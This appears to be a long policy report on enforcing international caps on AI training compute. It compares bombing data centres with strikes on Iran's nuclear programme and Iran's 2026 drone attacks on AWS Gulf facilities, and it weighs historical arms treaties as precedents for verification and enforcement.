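Most experts think the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm took over the equipment that controlled centrifuge speeds at Iran's Natanz plant. It sped the centrifuges up from about 1,064 revolutions a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes, let them run normally for weeks, and then slowed them almost to a stop. Meanwhile it showed operators recordings of normal readings, so they had little reason to suspect sabotage.

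The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington nonprofit that studies nuclear programmes, estimated in 2010 that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. American officials later told the journalist David Sanger that the worm had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who examined IAEA data, argued in 2013 that there was little evidence of a serious setback, because Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing. Iran replaced the broken machines and then installed thousands more.

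Stuxnet avoided a war and apparently killed nobody, which makes it an attractive model for sabotaging a training run. But it took years to design for one type of equipment, and security researchers exposed it in 2010 after it had spread to computers around the world.

A 2015 deal did more to limit enrichment. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. It would then have needed about a year to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, up from two or three months. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

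### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

By mid-June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, just below weapons grade. An IAEA report in May had found that Iran broke its obligations by hiding nuclear work and material at several sites. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* noted that the agency had no evidence of a current secret programme, and American intelligence believed that Iran had ended its warhead design work in 2003. The IAEA's board formally declared Iran in breach on 12 June. Israel started bombing the next day, and on 22 June the United States attacked the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

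The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). If so, that is more than 20 times as many as Stuxnet destroyed. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early American assessment estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, but the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributed disagreements between American and Israeli intelligence to their different doctrines, assumptions and tolerance for risk.

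Before the strikes, American intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards it eventually settled on nine months to a year, as Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reported. By these estimates, the strikes added only about six months to Iran's breakout time. It's not clear that Iran was building a bomb, so the strikes may not have delayed one.

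The gain was so small mainly because the bombing seems to have left most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent intact. That uranium was in cylinders the size of scuba tanks. As the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

The strikes also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported 17 months later that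 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran may have used this time to rebuild out of sight. Israeli intelligence believes it moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* had already identified the mountain as a place where Iran might restart its programme. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reported that the Pentagon has since been testing weapons that may reach deeper than the bombs it used in 2025.

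### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Israel hit several nuclear targets, but American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry. After two months, American intelligence had not changed its estimate of nine months to a year. Some analysts told Arab News that few important nuclear targets remained that anyone could destroy easily and safely. American officials considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take the uranium.

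The delay may be longer than the official estimate. Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks their loss makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. American strikes on air defences have also made it harder for Iran to protect a rushed attempt to build one.

But Iran's leaders may now want a bomb more. American agencies believe the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants one more than his father did, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. The agencies also judged in July that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In late October, Pakistan,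 Saudi Arabia and Turkey were holding talks with Iran to prevent another round of strikes, according to Altman's *Last-Ditch Meeting In Iran* (2026).

The attackers had damaged the machinery they knew about, but in November they still did not know where the enriched uranium, the most important material, was. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported the Institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms might be buried at Isfahan, with the rest at Fordow and Natanz. The IAEA could not check, because the only site it had inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

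### Which countries get bombed

Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two countries' foreign policies were far apart. An enforcer choosing whom to bomb for exceeding a compute cap might follow the same pattern, and judge a rival's data centre more harshly than a friend's.

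The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but an attack looked too dangerous because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul and American commanders expected a war to cause enormous casualties. A deal that year froze plutonium production until 2002, but North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment in the meantime. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

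Iraq and North Korea differed in too many ways for their histories to show that bombing works, even though Iraq never got a bomb and North Korea did. Iraq lost a war and then had inspectors for most of a decade, while North Korea had a powerful neighbour in China and could threaten a nearby capital. The freeze at Yongbyon also lasted eight years, considerably longer than the delay American intelligence thinks the 2025 strikes caused in Iran.

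Syria is the best example for supporters of air strikes. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, which the IAEA later judged very likely to have been built in secret, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and had little nuclear industry of its own, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuges. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited strikes may temporarily halt a programme, but that countries with advanced nuclear abilities may respond by trying harder, and that an attack can give the attacker a false sense of security.

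### Data centres as targets

Like Natanz, large AI data centres are fixed, use a lot of power and are full of specialised machines that few countries can make. In some ways they are easier targets. Bombing them releases no radiation, so an attacker does not have to strike before they start operating, and most are above ground with exposed cooling equipment.

How long the damage lasted would depend on whether the owner could replace the chips. A country that imports them would be in Syria's position if its suppliers refused to sell more. A country with its own chip factories, or a friendly supplier, would be closer to Iran's position but could rebuild much faster, because the industry makes chips by the million. Scher and colleagues warn that bottlenecks in the chip supply are more likely to ease the longer governments wait to reach an agreement.

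Better algorithms would also help the owner recover. MIRI assumes that they improve threefold each year, a rate at which uranium enrichment does not get easier. If that is right, a developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips would need a little over two years before it could again train a model of the same ability in the same time.

The timing of an attack on a data centre matters because trained models are easy to copy. Iran's uranium survived the bombing, but someone would have to carry it out of tunnels under constant satellite surveillance. A terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Bombing the data centre after training finished would probably leave the owner with the model, though with fewer computers to run it on.

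Evidence of a forbidden training run would also be harder to find. Uranium work leaves particles that inspectors can detect years later, which is how the IAEA discovered activity at sites Iran had never declared. A training run leaves no such trace in the building once the owner has erased the records. An attacker would therefore depend more on intercepted messages and informants, the kind of evidence that misled governments about Iraq in 2003. If the attack also ended inspections, as it did in Iran, any surviving chips would be even harder to find.

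Data centres also differ from nuclear sites in who else depends on them. Few people outside Iran noticed when Natanz stopped working, but a large data centre may support banks, hospitals and government services in several countries while one of its customers trains a model. Bombing it would harm people who had nothing to do with the violation, including some in the attacker's own country. A state much weaker than the United States can also do this kind of damage, as Iran did to cloud facilities in the Gulf in 2026.

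## Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones attacked Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. AWS is the Amazon division that rents out computing power. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind. Although Iran was not enforcing a limit on AI, the strikes are the best available evidence of what happens when someone bombs large data centres.

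### Six months of attacks

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one group. The UAE region has three. AWS (2026) reported on its public status page that "objects" hit a data centre in one zone on the afternoon of 1 March and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. The next morning, a second UAE zone and one in Bahrain also lost power. Amazon then confirmed that drones had hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that another drone had come down near one in Bahrain.

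The outages disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. They also affected Bedrock, which Amazon's customers use to run AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build them.

More attacks followed. On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region again. Kantrowitz (2026) reported an internal Amazon memo from about the start of April that described one zone in Bahrain and one in Dubai as "hard down". The whole Bahrain region stopped working in April after a second zone failed. On 21 July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC (2026) could not verify this, and Amazon's status page listed no attack in July.

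Amazon's forecasts for the UAE became steadily worse:

| Date | What Amazon told customers in the UAE |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery is several hours away |
| 2 March | Recovery will take at least a day |
| 30 April | Recovery will take several months |
| 15 September | Amazon cannot restore anything held only in the first zone hit |

On 15 September Amazon also gave up on everything stored only in Bahrain. In mid-November it still listed both regions as disrupted.

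The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that American forces do use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. But UNIDIR found no public information on whether these data centres were helping the war effort. In July the Guards instead cited retaliation for American strikes on the site of a planned nuclear power station at Darkhovin, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The change suggests that Iran chose the data centres partly because they were American property within easy reach.

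### Cheap drones against large buildings

The Guardian, quoted in Parekh's *AI*, identified the first weapon as a Shahed 136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. Outside estimates usually put its price between $20,000 and $50,000, roughly the launch price of one H100. In Bahrain, the first drone put the building out of action without hitting it.

Cloud companies prepare for hackers and natural disasters, but UNIDIR notes that they never designed their data centres to withstand military attack. Protecting them would be extremely expensive, because the largest are the size of small cities.

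Each hit cost Iran more than the price of one drone, because air defences shot down some of the drones it launched. Nobody has published how many drones Iran aimed at Amazon's data centres.

The length of the outage is also a poor measure of how much damage a few drones can do, because Amazon had to make repairs during a war. It had to keep its staff safe, work with local authorities and wait for permission to turn the power back on. Iran attacked again in the following weeks, and fighting resumed in July. An owner in peacetime would probably rebuild faster, so an enforcer who wanted a site to stay shut might have to keep bombing it.

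### Whether the chips survived

Amazon has not said how many servers or chips it lost. The first outage began when firefighters switched off the electricity, which does not permanently damage chips. AWS also reported structural damage, broken power equipment and water damage from firefighting, which can ruin servers.

Amazon gave up on the data in the first UAE zone after six months, which suggests that much of the storage equipment there was beyond repair. If only the power and cooling had failed, technicians could eventually have reconnected the disks or moved them to another building. The data loss in Bahrain is harder to interpret because two zones failed there. Some AWS services spread a customer's data over several zones so that it survives the loss of one, but with two lost, even undamaged disks may have held only useless fragments.

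None of this shows how many AI chips the buildings contained or what happened to them. Someone enforcing a compute cap would need to know both, because an owner can move surviving chips to another building and continue the forbidden training run. Amazon's engineers took six months to finish their assessment even though they could go inside, while a foreign government would have to judge the damage from satellite images of a burnt roof.

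### Moving the work elsewhere

On 2 March, Amazon began urging customers to move and suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to AWS, most Bahrain customers moved before the region failed in April. Others later rebuilt from backups, and those who had kept the only copy of their data in Bahrain lost it. Many customers had relied on a second zone in the same region as their backup. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

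An AI developer who kept a copy of a half-trained model elsewhere could also resume training, but would have more trouble finding somewhere to do it. A frontier training run needs a large cluster of AI chips, whereas a bank's website can run on ordinary servers almost anywhere. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is.

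A large company that lost a data centre could free up chips elsewhere by postponing other work. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and AWS had record revenue in the second quarter despite losing capacity in Bahrain. Bombing one of its sites would delay a training run, but stopping the run would require controlling or destroying every other cluster that could take over. A small developer with one data centre would be much easier to stop.

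### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, whether or not they had a right to start fighting. The limits on preventive self-defence, which made the Osirak raid unlawful, concern only the right to start. The main rules on targets are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified it, but most governments treat these rules as binding on everyone.

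An attacker may strike a building only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a "definite military advantage" at the time. A data centre that processes intelligence or helps an army choose targets could meet both conditions, even if a private company owns it and most of its customers are civilians. UNIDIR adds that the attacker should assess the advantage without considering backup sites. This seems debatable, since destroying a building brings little advantage if the army's work moves elsewhere within minutes.

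The attacker must also do everything feasible to check the target beforehand, and must treat it as civilian if doubt remains. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, a paper for the foundation ICT4Peace, argues that checking is especially hard with cloud computing, because cloud companies shift jobs between buildings and outsiders can't see which jobs are running where. Buzatu concludes that the public evidence does not establish that Iran's strikes were lawful, and rejects treating a whole data centre as military just because some military work might pass through it.

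Even when a data centre is a lawful target, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The more civilians depend on a data centre, the stronger the case for finding another way to stop the military work. Lawyers disagree about how far lost data and interrupted services count as harm. Destroying a hospital's patient records could endanger lives, while a day without food delivery is mostly an inconvenience.

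Governments that host data centres must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, which might include keeping military and civilian computing in separate buildings. Buzatu recommends this and gives South Korea's dedicated defence data centre as an example. But armies have a strong reason to keep sharing facilities with civilians, because commercial companies can usually offer better technology sooner.

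An army may also use data centres in a country that isn't fighting. UNIDIR warns that a state at war might feel compelled to strike far beyond the battlefield, which could bring other countries into the war. Neutral territory is normally off limits to attack. Iran could argue that the UAE and Bahrain had given up that protection by hosting American bases. The two countries could answer that a company renting servers to anyone who pays does not make the country where it operates a party to the war. A 1907 Hague convention, for instance, does not require neutral countries to stop armies from using privately owned telegraph cables.

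These rules would make it hard to justify bombing a data centre to enforce a compute cap. A company training an oversized model for paying customers is not contributing to military action, even if it has clearly broken the cap. The attacker would have to show that someone intended the model for military use and that destroying the building would bring a definite advantage. A vague fear of what the model might become would not be enough. Attacking an army's own AI project would be much easier to justify, even if the project stayed under the cap.

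### Bunkers, air defence and leaving the Gulf

Companies had begun protecting some data centres before the war, according to Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, but hardened sites cost more. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that underground construction is much slower than ordinary construction. Rock overhead would protect the chips from a Shahed drone, but the site would still need outside power and a way to remove heat, and the owner would have to protect that equipment too.

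Air defence can cover several sites at once but can't guarantee their safety. In Dubai, debris from an interception damaged an Oracle building, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Governments may also need the same interceptors for airports, oil facilities and military bases. Companies and host governments haven't settled who should pay to defend private data centres.

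A company can instead put its computers somewhere safer. In May 2025, the UAE announced that OpenAI would be the first tenant of a new five-gigawatt complex and would eventually take one gigawatt. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI still had not signed a lease. One gigawatt could power about a million H100-equivalents, so if the strikes caused the delay, the threat of further attacks may have deprived the Gulf of far more computing power than the explosions did. However, OpenAI had already gone nine months without signing before the war began.

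AGSI thinks the attacks changed the risk of investing in Gulf AI. Soliman (2026) argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, that Iran had failed to end those plans. The later news about OpenAI makes this look a little optimistic, but Amazon says it will stay in both countries and is replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE. Amazon is also spending about $18 billion on data centres in Louisiana, but it announced two-thirds of that in February, before the first strike, so the spending is not good evidence that companies are moving their computers home because of Iran.

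### What a weaker state can reach

Iran has a far weaker military than the United States, yet it put two regions of a leading American cloud company out of action. It could do so because both are within about 300 kilometres of its coast. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, far beyond the range of a Shahed drone. A country like Iran can therefore threaten its neighbours' data centres and the foreign sites of American companies, but not most of the chips used to train frontier models.

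Distance may not protect those chips forever. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones, smuggled into Russia in lorries, to attack bombers at air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. A similar attack could conceivably target the cooling equipment of an American data centre. But it would take months of secret preparation and might work only once, and an enforcer must be able to respond whenever someone breaks the cap.

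The attacker would also have to survive retaliation. Iran was already under attack when it struck Amazon data centres in March, so it had less to lose than a country at peace. By 21 July, American forces had bombed Iran for ten nights in a row. A weak state that attacked an American data centre over a forbidden training run would be starting such a war, and its opponent could move the training run to another site.

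## Three arms treaties: warships, nuclear weapons and germ weapons

States have limited weapons by treaty far more often than by bombing each other's factories. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave some navies larger battleship quotas than others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all its other members. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons for everyone but provides no inspectors. The histories of these treaties show how limits have worked for strong countries and for secretive ones, though AI is not much like any of these weapons.

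### How three navies agreed on 5:5:3

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battleships that they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building battleships for ten years, scrap the ones under construction, and fix the total tonnage of their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with Japan's the smallest.

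Hughes said the ratio reflected the fleets' existing strength, but that depended on which ships were counted. The Japanese delegation put the ratio for Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Japanese planners thought they needed 70 per cent of the American fleet to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached about the same figure, so they insisted on 60 per cent.

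American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, which told Hughes the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, overruled his own officers and accepted the 60 per cent ratio. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw an advantage in limits that would shrink the American fleet too. He also obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American and British fleets to operate near Japan.

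Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan could keep 315,000, or 60 per cent as much. A limit of 70 per cent would have given Japan another 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half ships of the largest size allowed. The United States scrapped or cancelled 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. The treaty named the ships each navy could keep, so anyone who could see the harbour could check.

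### Overweight ships and Japan's exit

The treaty had no inspectors and no penalties. Each navy watched the others through attachés and spies, and could respond to cheating only by protesting or building more ships. No signatory was exempt, but the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers or submarines. Most parties found some way round the rules:

| Navy | Ships | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nelson-class battleships | Filled anti-torpedo compartments with water and classed it as reserve boiler water, which did not count as weight |
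| United States | Carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | Claimed 3,000 extra tons each under a rule for rebuilding older ships |
| Japan | Carrier *Ryūjō* | Designed it below 10,000 tons, too small to count as a carrier |
| Italy | Littorio-class battleships | Built them at more than 40,000 tons and reported them as within the 35,000-ton limit |
| France | Battleships *Richelieu* and *Jean Bart* | Started both, though together with two earlier ships they exceeded France's quota for new battleships |

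Italy faced no penalty for its false figures. When Britain objected to the French ships, France replied that Britain had just made its own naval deal with Germany, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. These violations were fairly small because foreign attachés could count battleships, though they could not weigh them. The limit on battleships also pushed navies to compete in cruisers, which they all built up to the 10,000 tons allowed for each.

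Japan left for political reasons more than military ones. Many of its officers regarded the ratio as an insult, and their faction gained influence after a 1930 treaty extended the limits to smaller ships. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought leaving was a mistake. He called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties", knowing that American factories could outbuild Japan by much more than five to three, as they did during the Second World War.

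Unequal limits can therefore help the weaker side if the stronger side would otherwise have pulled further ahead, though the weaker side's public may see only the inequality.

Japan was already designing the battleship *Yamato*, at nearly twice the treaty's maximum weight, and kept the size of its guns secret until after the war. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice, so rival navies had plenty of time to respond.

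### A ratio for computing power

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds the naval treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on ships that had not yet been built, much as a compute cap limits future training runs. Finke suggests that a country leaving an AI agreement should give four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. This would let members respond if an outsider started to catch up.

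A limit on training compute would also give countries little warning of each other's violations. A country could spend four months preparing a data centre with 100,000 H100s, then train past the highest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, in another four. A chip cluster is much easier to hide than a battleship, so a large violation could begin without warning.

Most proposed caps apply the same limit to every country's training runs, but a freeze on the number of chips would lock in an unequal ratio, like the 5:5:3 ratio for warships. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China probably less than a tenth, so a freeze would leave China much further behind than Japan was in 1922. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any agreement that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten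 to throttle, presumably, China's AI progress to encourage a mutual deal. Japan's experience suggests that a government pressed into such a deal might sign it and leave later.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets members keep their nuclear weapons if they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material. The five accept inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer.

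In exchange, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper on technology races, traces how this bargain came about. By the end of 1966 the Americans and Soviets had agreed that nobody should pass nuclear weapons to countries without them. Those countries, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to being permanently divided from the countries that had one. The superpowers then added the promises on technology and disarmament. Some historians doubt that the United States saw this as a trade, but the countries giving up the bomb clearly wanted something in return.

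Countries without nuclear weapons still complain that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. Russia and the United States have dismantled most of their Cold War arsenals, but New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, expired in 2026. More than 90 countries have signed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them has any.

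The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended in deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames one regional dispute each time, most recently over Iran. Unequal treatment was therefore not the only problem. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament as well as non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

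### Whether the treaty slowed the spread of the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, although about 40 could build them. This small number is the best argument for the treaty, but other things also discouraged proliferation, especially American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan. Countries with no interest in a bomb also had the least to lose by signing, so a low rate of proliferation among members does not prove that the treaty restrained them.

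Statistical studies reviewed by Stafford and Trager found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons, perhaps because it gives them useful skills. But one of the same studies found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Another found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some governments to join, since most suppliers began to require membership after India's nuclear test in 1974. The treaty probably slowed proliferation, though nobody can say how many more countries would have built weapons without it.

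### What happened to the nuclear cheats

The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it. Its 35-member board, where 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, refers serious cases to the UN Security Council. The five countries that are allowed to keep nuclear weapons are also the five with a veto on the Council.

Inspectors have missed secret nuclear programmes for years. Iraq hid most of its work until it lost the 1991 war. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's programme in 2002, several years after it began, and Iran then faced sanctions and eventually air strikes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader.

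North Korea fared better, at least in military terms. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect, and in 2003 claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave. According to Finke, no other country has used the withdrawal clause, and many members do not accept that North Korea used it lawfully. North Korea has endured heavy sanctions, but it has nuclear weapons and no country has invaded it.

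India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't violate it by building nuclear weapons. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear suppliers to let India buy civilian technology anyway, which gave India much of what members had received for renouncing the bomb. A government could reasonably conclude from these cases that the dangerous time is before the weapon is ready. It would be bad if an AI agreement gave the same impression, because a hidden project would have more reason to hurry.

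### Haves and have-nots in AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, and many writers have proposed an "IAEA for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that the idea has met considerable criticism. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by its enrichment, but the same AI chips can run a model for customers one day and train a forbidden one the next. A supplier can also stop sending reactor fuel to a country that cheats, but it cannot take back a copied model.

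A compute cap could also create haves and have-nots. Under the MIRI draft, developers could keep using models they had already trained but could train new ones with no more than 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI would therefore keep GPT-6 Astra, which took about 940 times as much, while a newcomer in India or Brazil could never train anything on the same scale. The draft could offer the newcomer access to existing AI, much as the nuclear treaty offers reactors, but the model's owner would set the terms.

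Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to work out when such an exchange would hold. In the model, a leader and a laggard are racing towards a form of AI that would give the winner a decisive advantage. The leader can share some of its lesser discoveries if the laggard agrees to do no research of its own. If the prize is large, the deal works only when the gap between them is moderate, because a laggard far behind is too weak to make the leader share and one close behind would rather race.

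A country that is behind in an arms race may refuse cash to stop its research but accept a share of the leader's technology. If it took the cash, it would fall further behind until the leader could safely stop paying. Shared technology keeps it close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

A laggard that did research in secret would still receive the leader's discoveries, so it would never fall further behind than when it signed. In some versions of the model, this makes cheating worthwhile, and the leader refuses to share. In others, the deal holds even though the leader can't monitor the laggard at all, for instance because the decisive AI is a long way off or accidents would do great harm. But the deal restrains only the laggard, while a compute cap is supposed to stop the leader too. The nuclear treaty is a poor precedent for such a cap because it let the leaders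 keep their weapons.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans all its members equally from making or keeping germ weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't think it needed germ weapons. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and the Americans did not insist on them. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

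Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons work under the cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts Biopreparat's staff at more than 50,000, while other estimates run from 30,000 to 40,000. Its staff produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox, prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile, and engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Some of the factories also made civilian products, which gave the Soviet Union an innocent explanation for them.

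In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Foreign researchers could visit and map the cases only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they found that most lay in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The cause took 13 years to settle, until Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

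Western governments learned the size of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than Western agencies had suspected. Ken Alibek, the organisation's second-in-command, confirmed this after moving to the United States in 1992. The Soviet Union had been cheating since the day the convention took effect, and for 14 years Western governments had not known the scale of it.

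This is discouraging for anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose a hidden AI project. If each of 40,000 employees had a 0.5 per cent chance of talking in a given year, a government should expect 200 leaks that year. The Soviet Union closed its borders, watched its scientists and told many of them little about the purpose of their work. Few countries could do all of that today, but those that could are among the most likely to try to hide an AI project.

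### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union suffered almost no punishment. The American and British governments raised Pasechnik's information with Mikhail Gorbachev privately, because they wanted his cooperation on other matters. Western experts visited some Biopreparat sites from 1991, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. The United States later paid to dismantle a Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan. According to Finke, the United States still accuses Russia of violating the convention.

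The programme brought little visible benefit either. The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a war with the West, and they could not deter an enemy who did not know about them. They might have given it a large advantage in a world war, since its rivals had no defence against some of the engineered strains. The government spent a great deal of money on the programme, which killed some Soviet citizens.

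A hidden AI project could be much more rewarding than a hidden germ weapons programme. Its owner could use a more capable model every day for hacking, weapons design or further AI research, without waiting for a war or revealing the model to the public. A leak also wouldn't poison people nearby, so it might not attract attention as the Sverdlovsk leak did. The Soviet case shows that a government can hide an enormous violation, but the temptation to do so is probably stronger with AI.

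### Why countries refuse inspections

Members of the convention later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report two American objections, that inspectors might expose companies' trade secrets and that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Meeting the second objection would have strengthened the first, since inspections intrusive enough to catch the cheat would expose even more secrets. Rejecting the draft protected the privacy of American drug companies, but also that of anyone making weapons.

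In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects the same difficulty with AI. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre to rule out forbidden training may also learn how a rival trains its models or where its defences are weak. Chips that certify their own use could reveal less. But AI tools that are better at spotting violations in the records would also be better at extracting secrets from them, so better tools could make governments less willing to allow verification.

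Daley also doubts that AI rivals would have the same reasons for restraint as nuclear rivals did. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept rough equality because each could destroy the other. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to let a rival monitor it.

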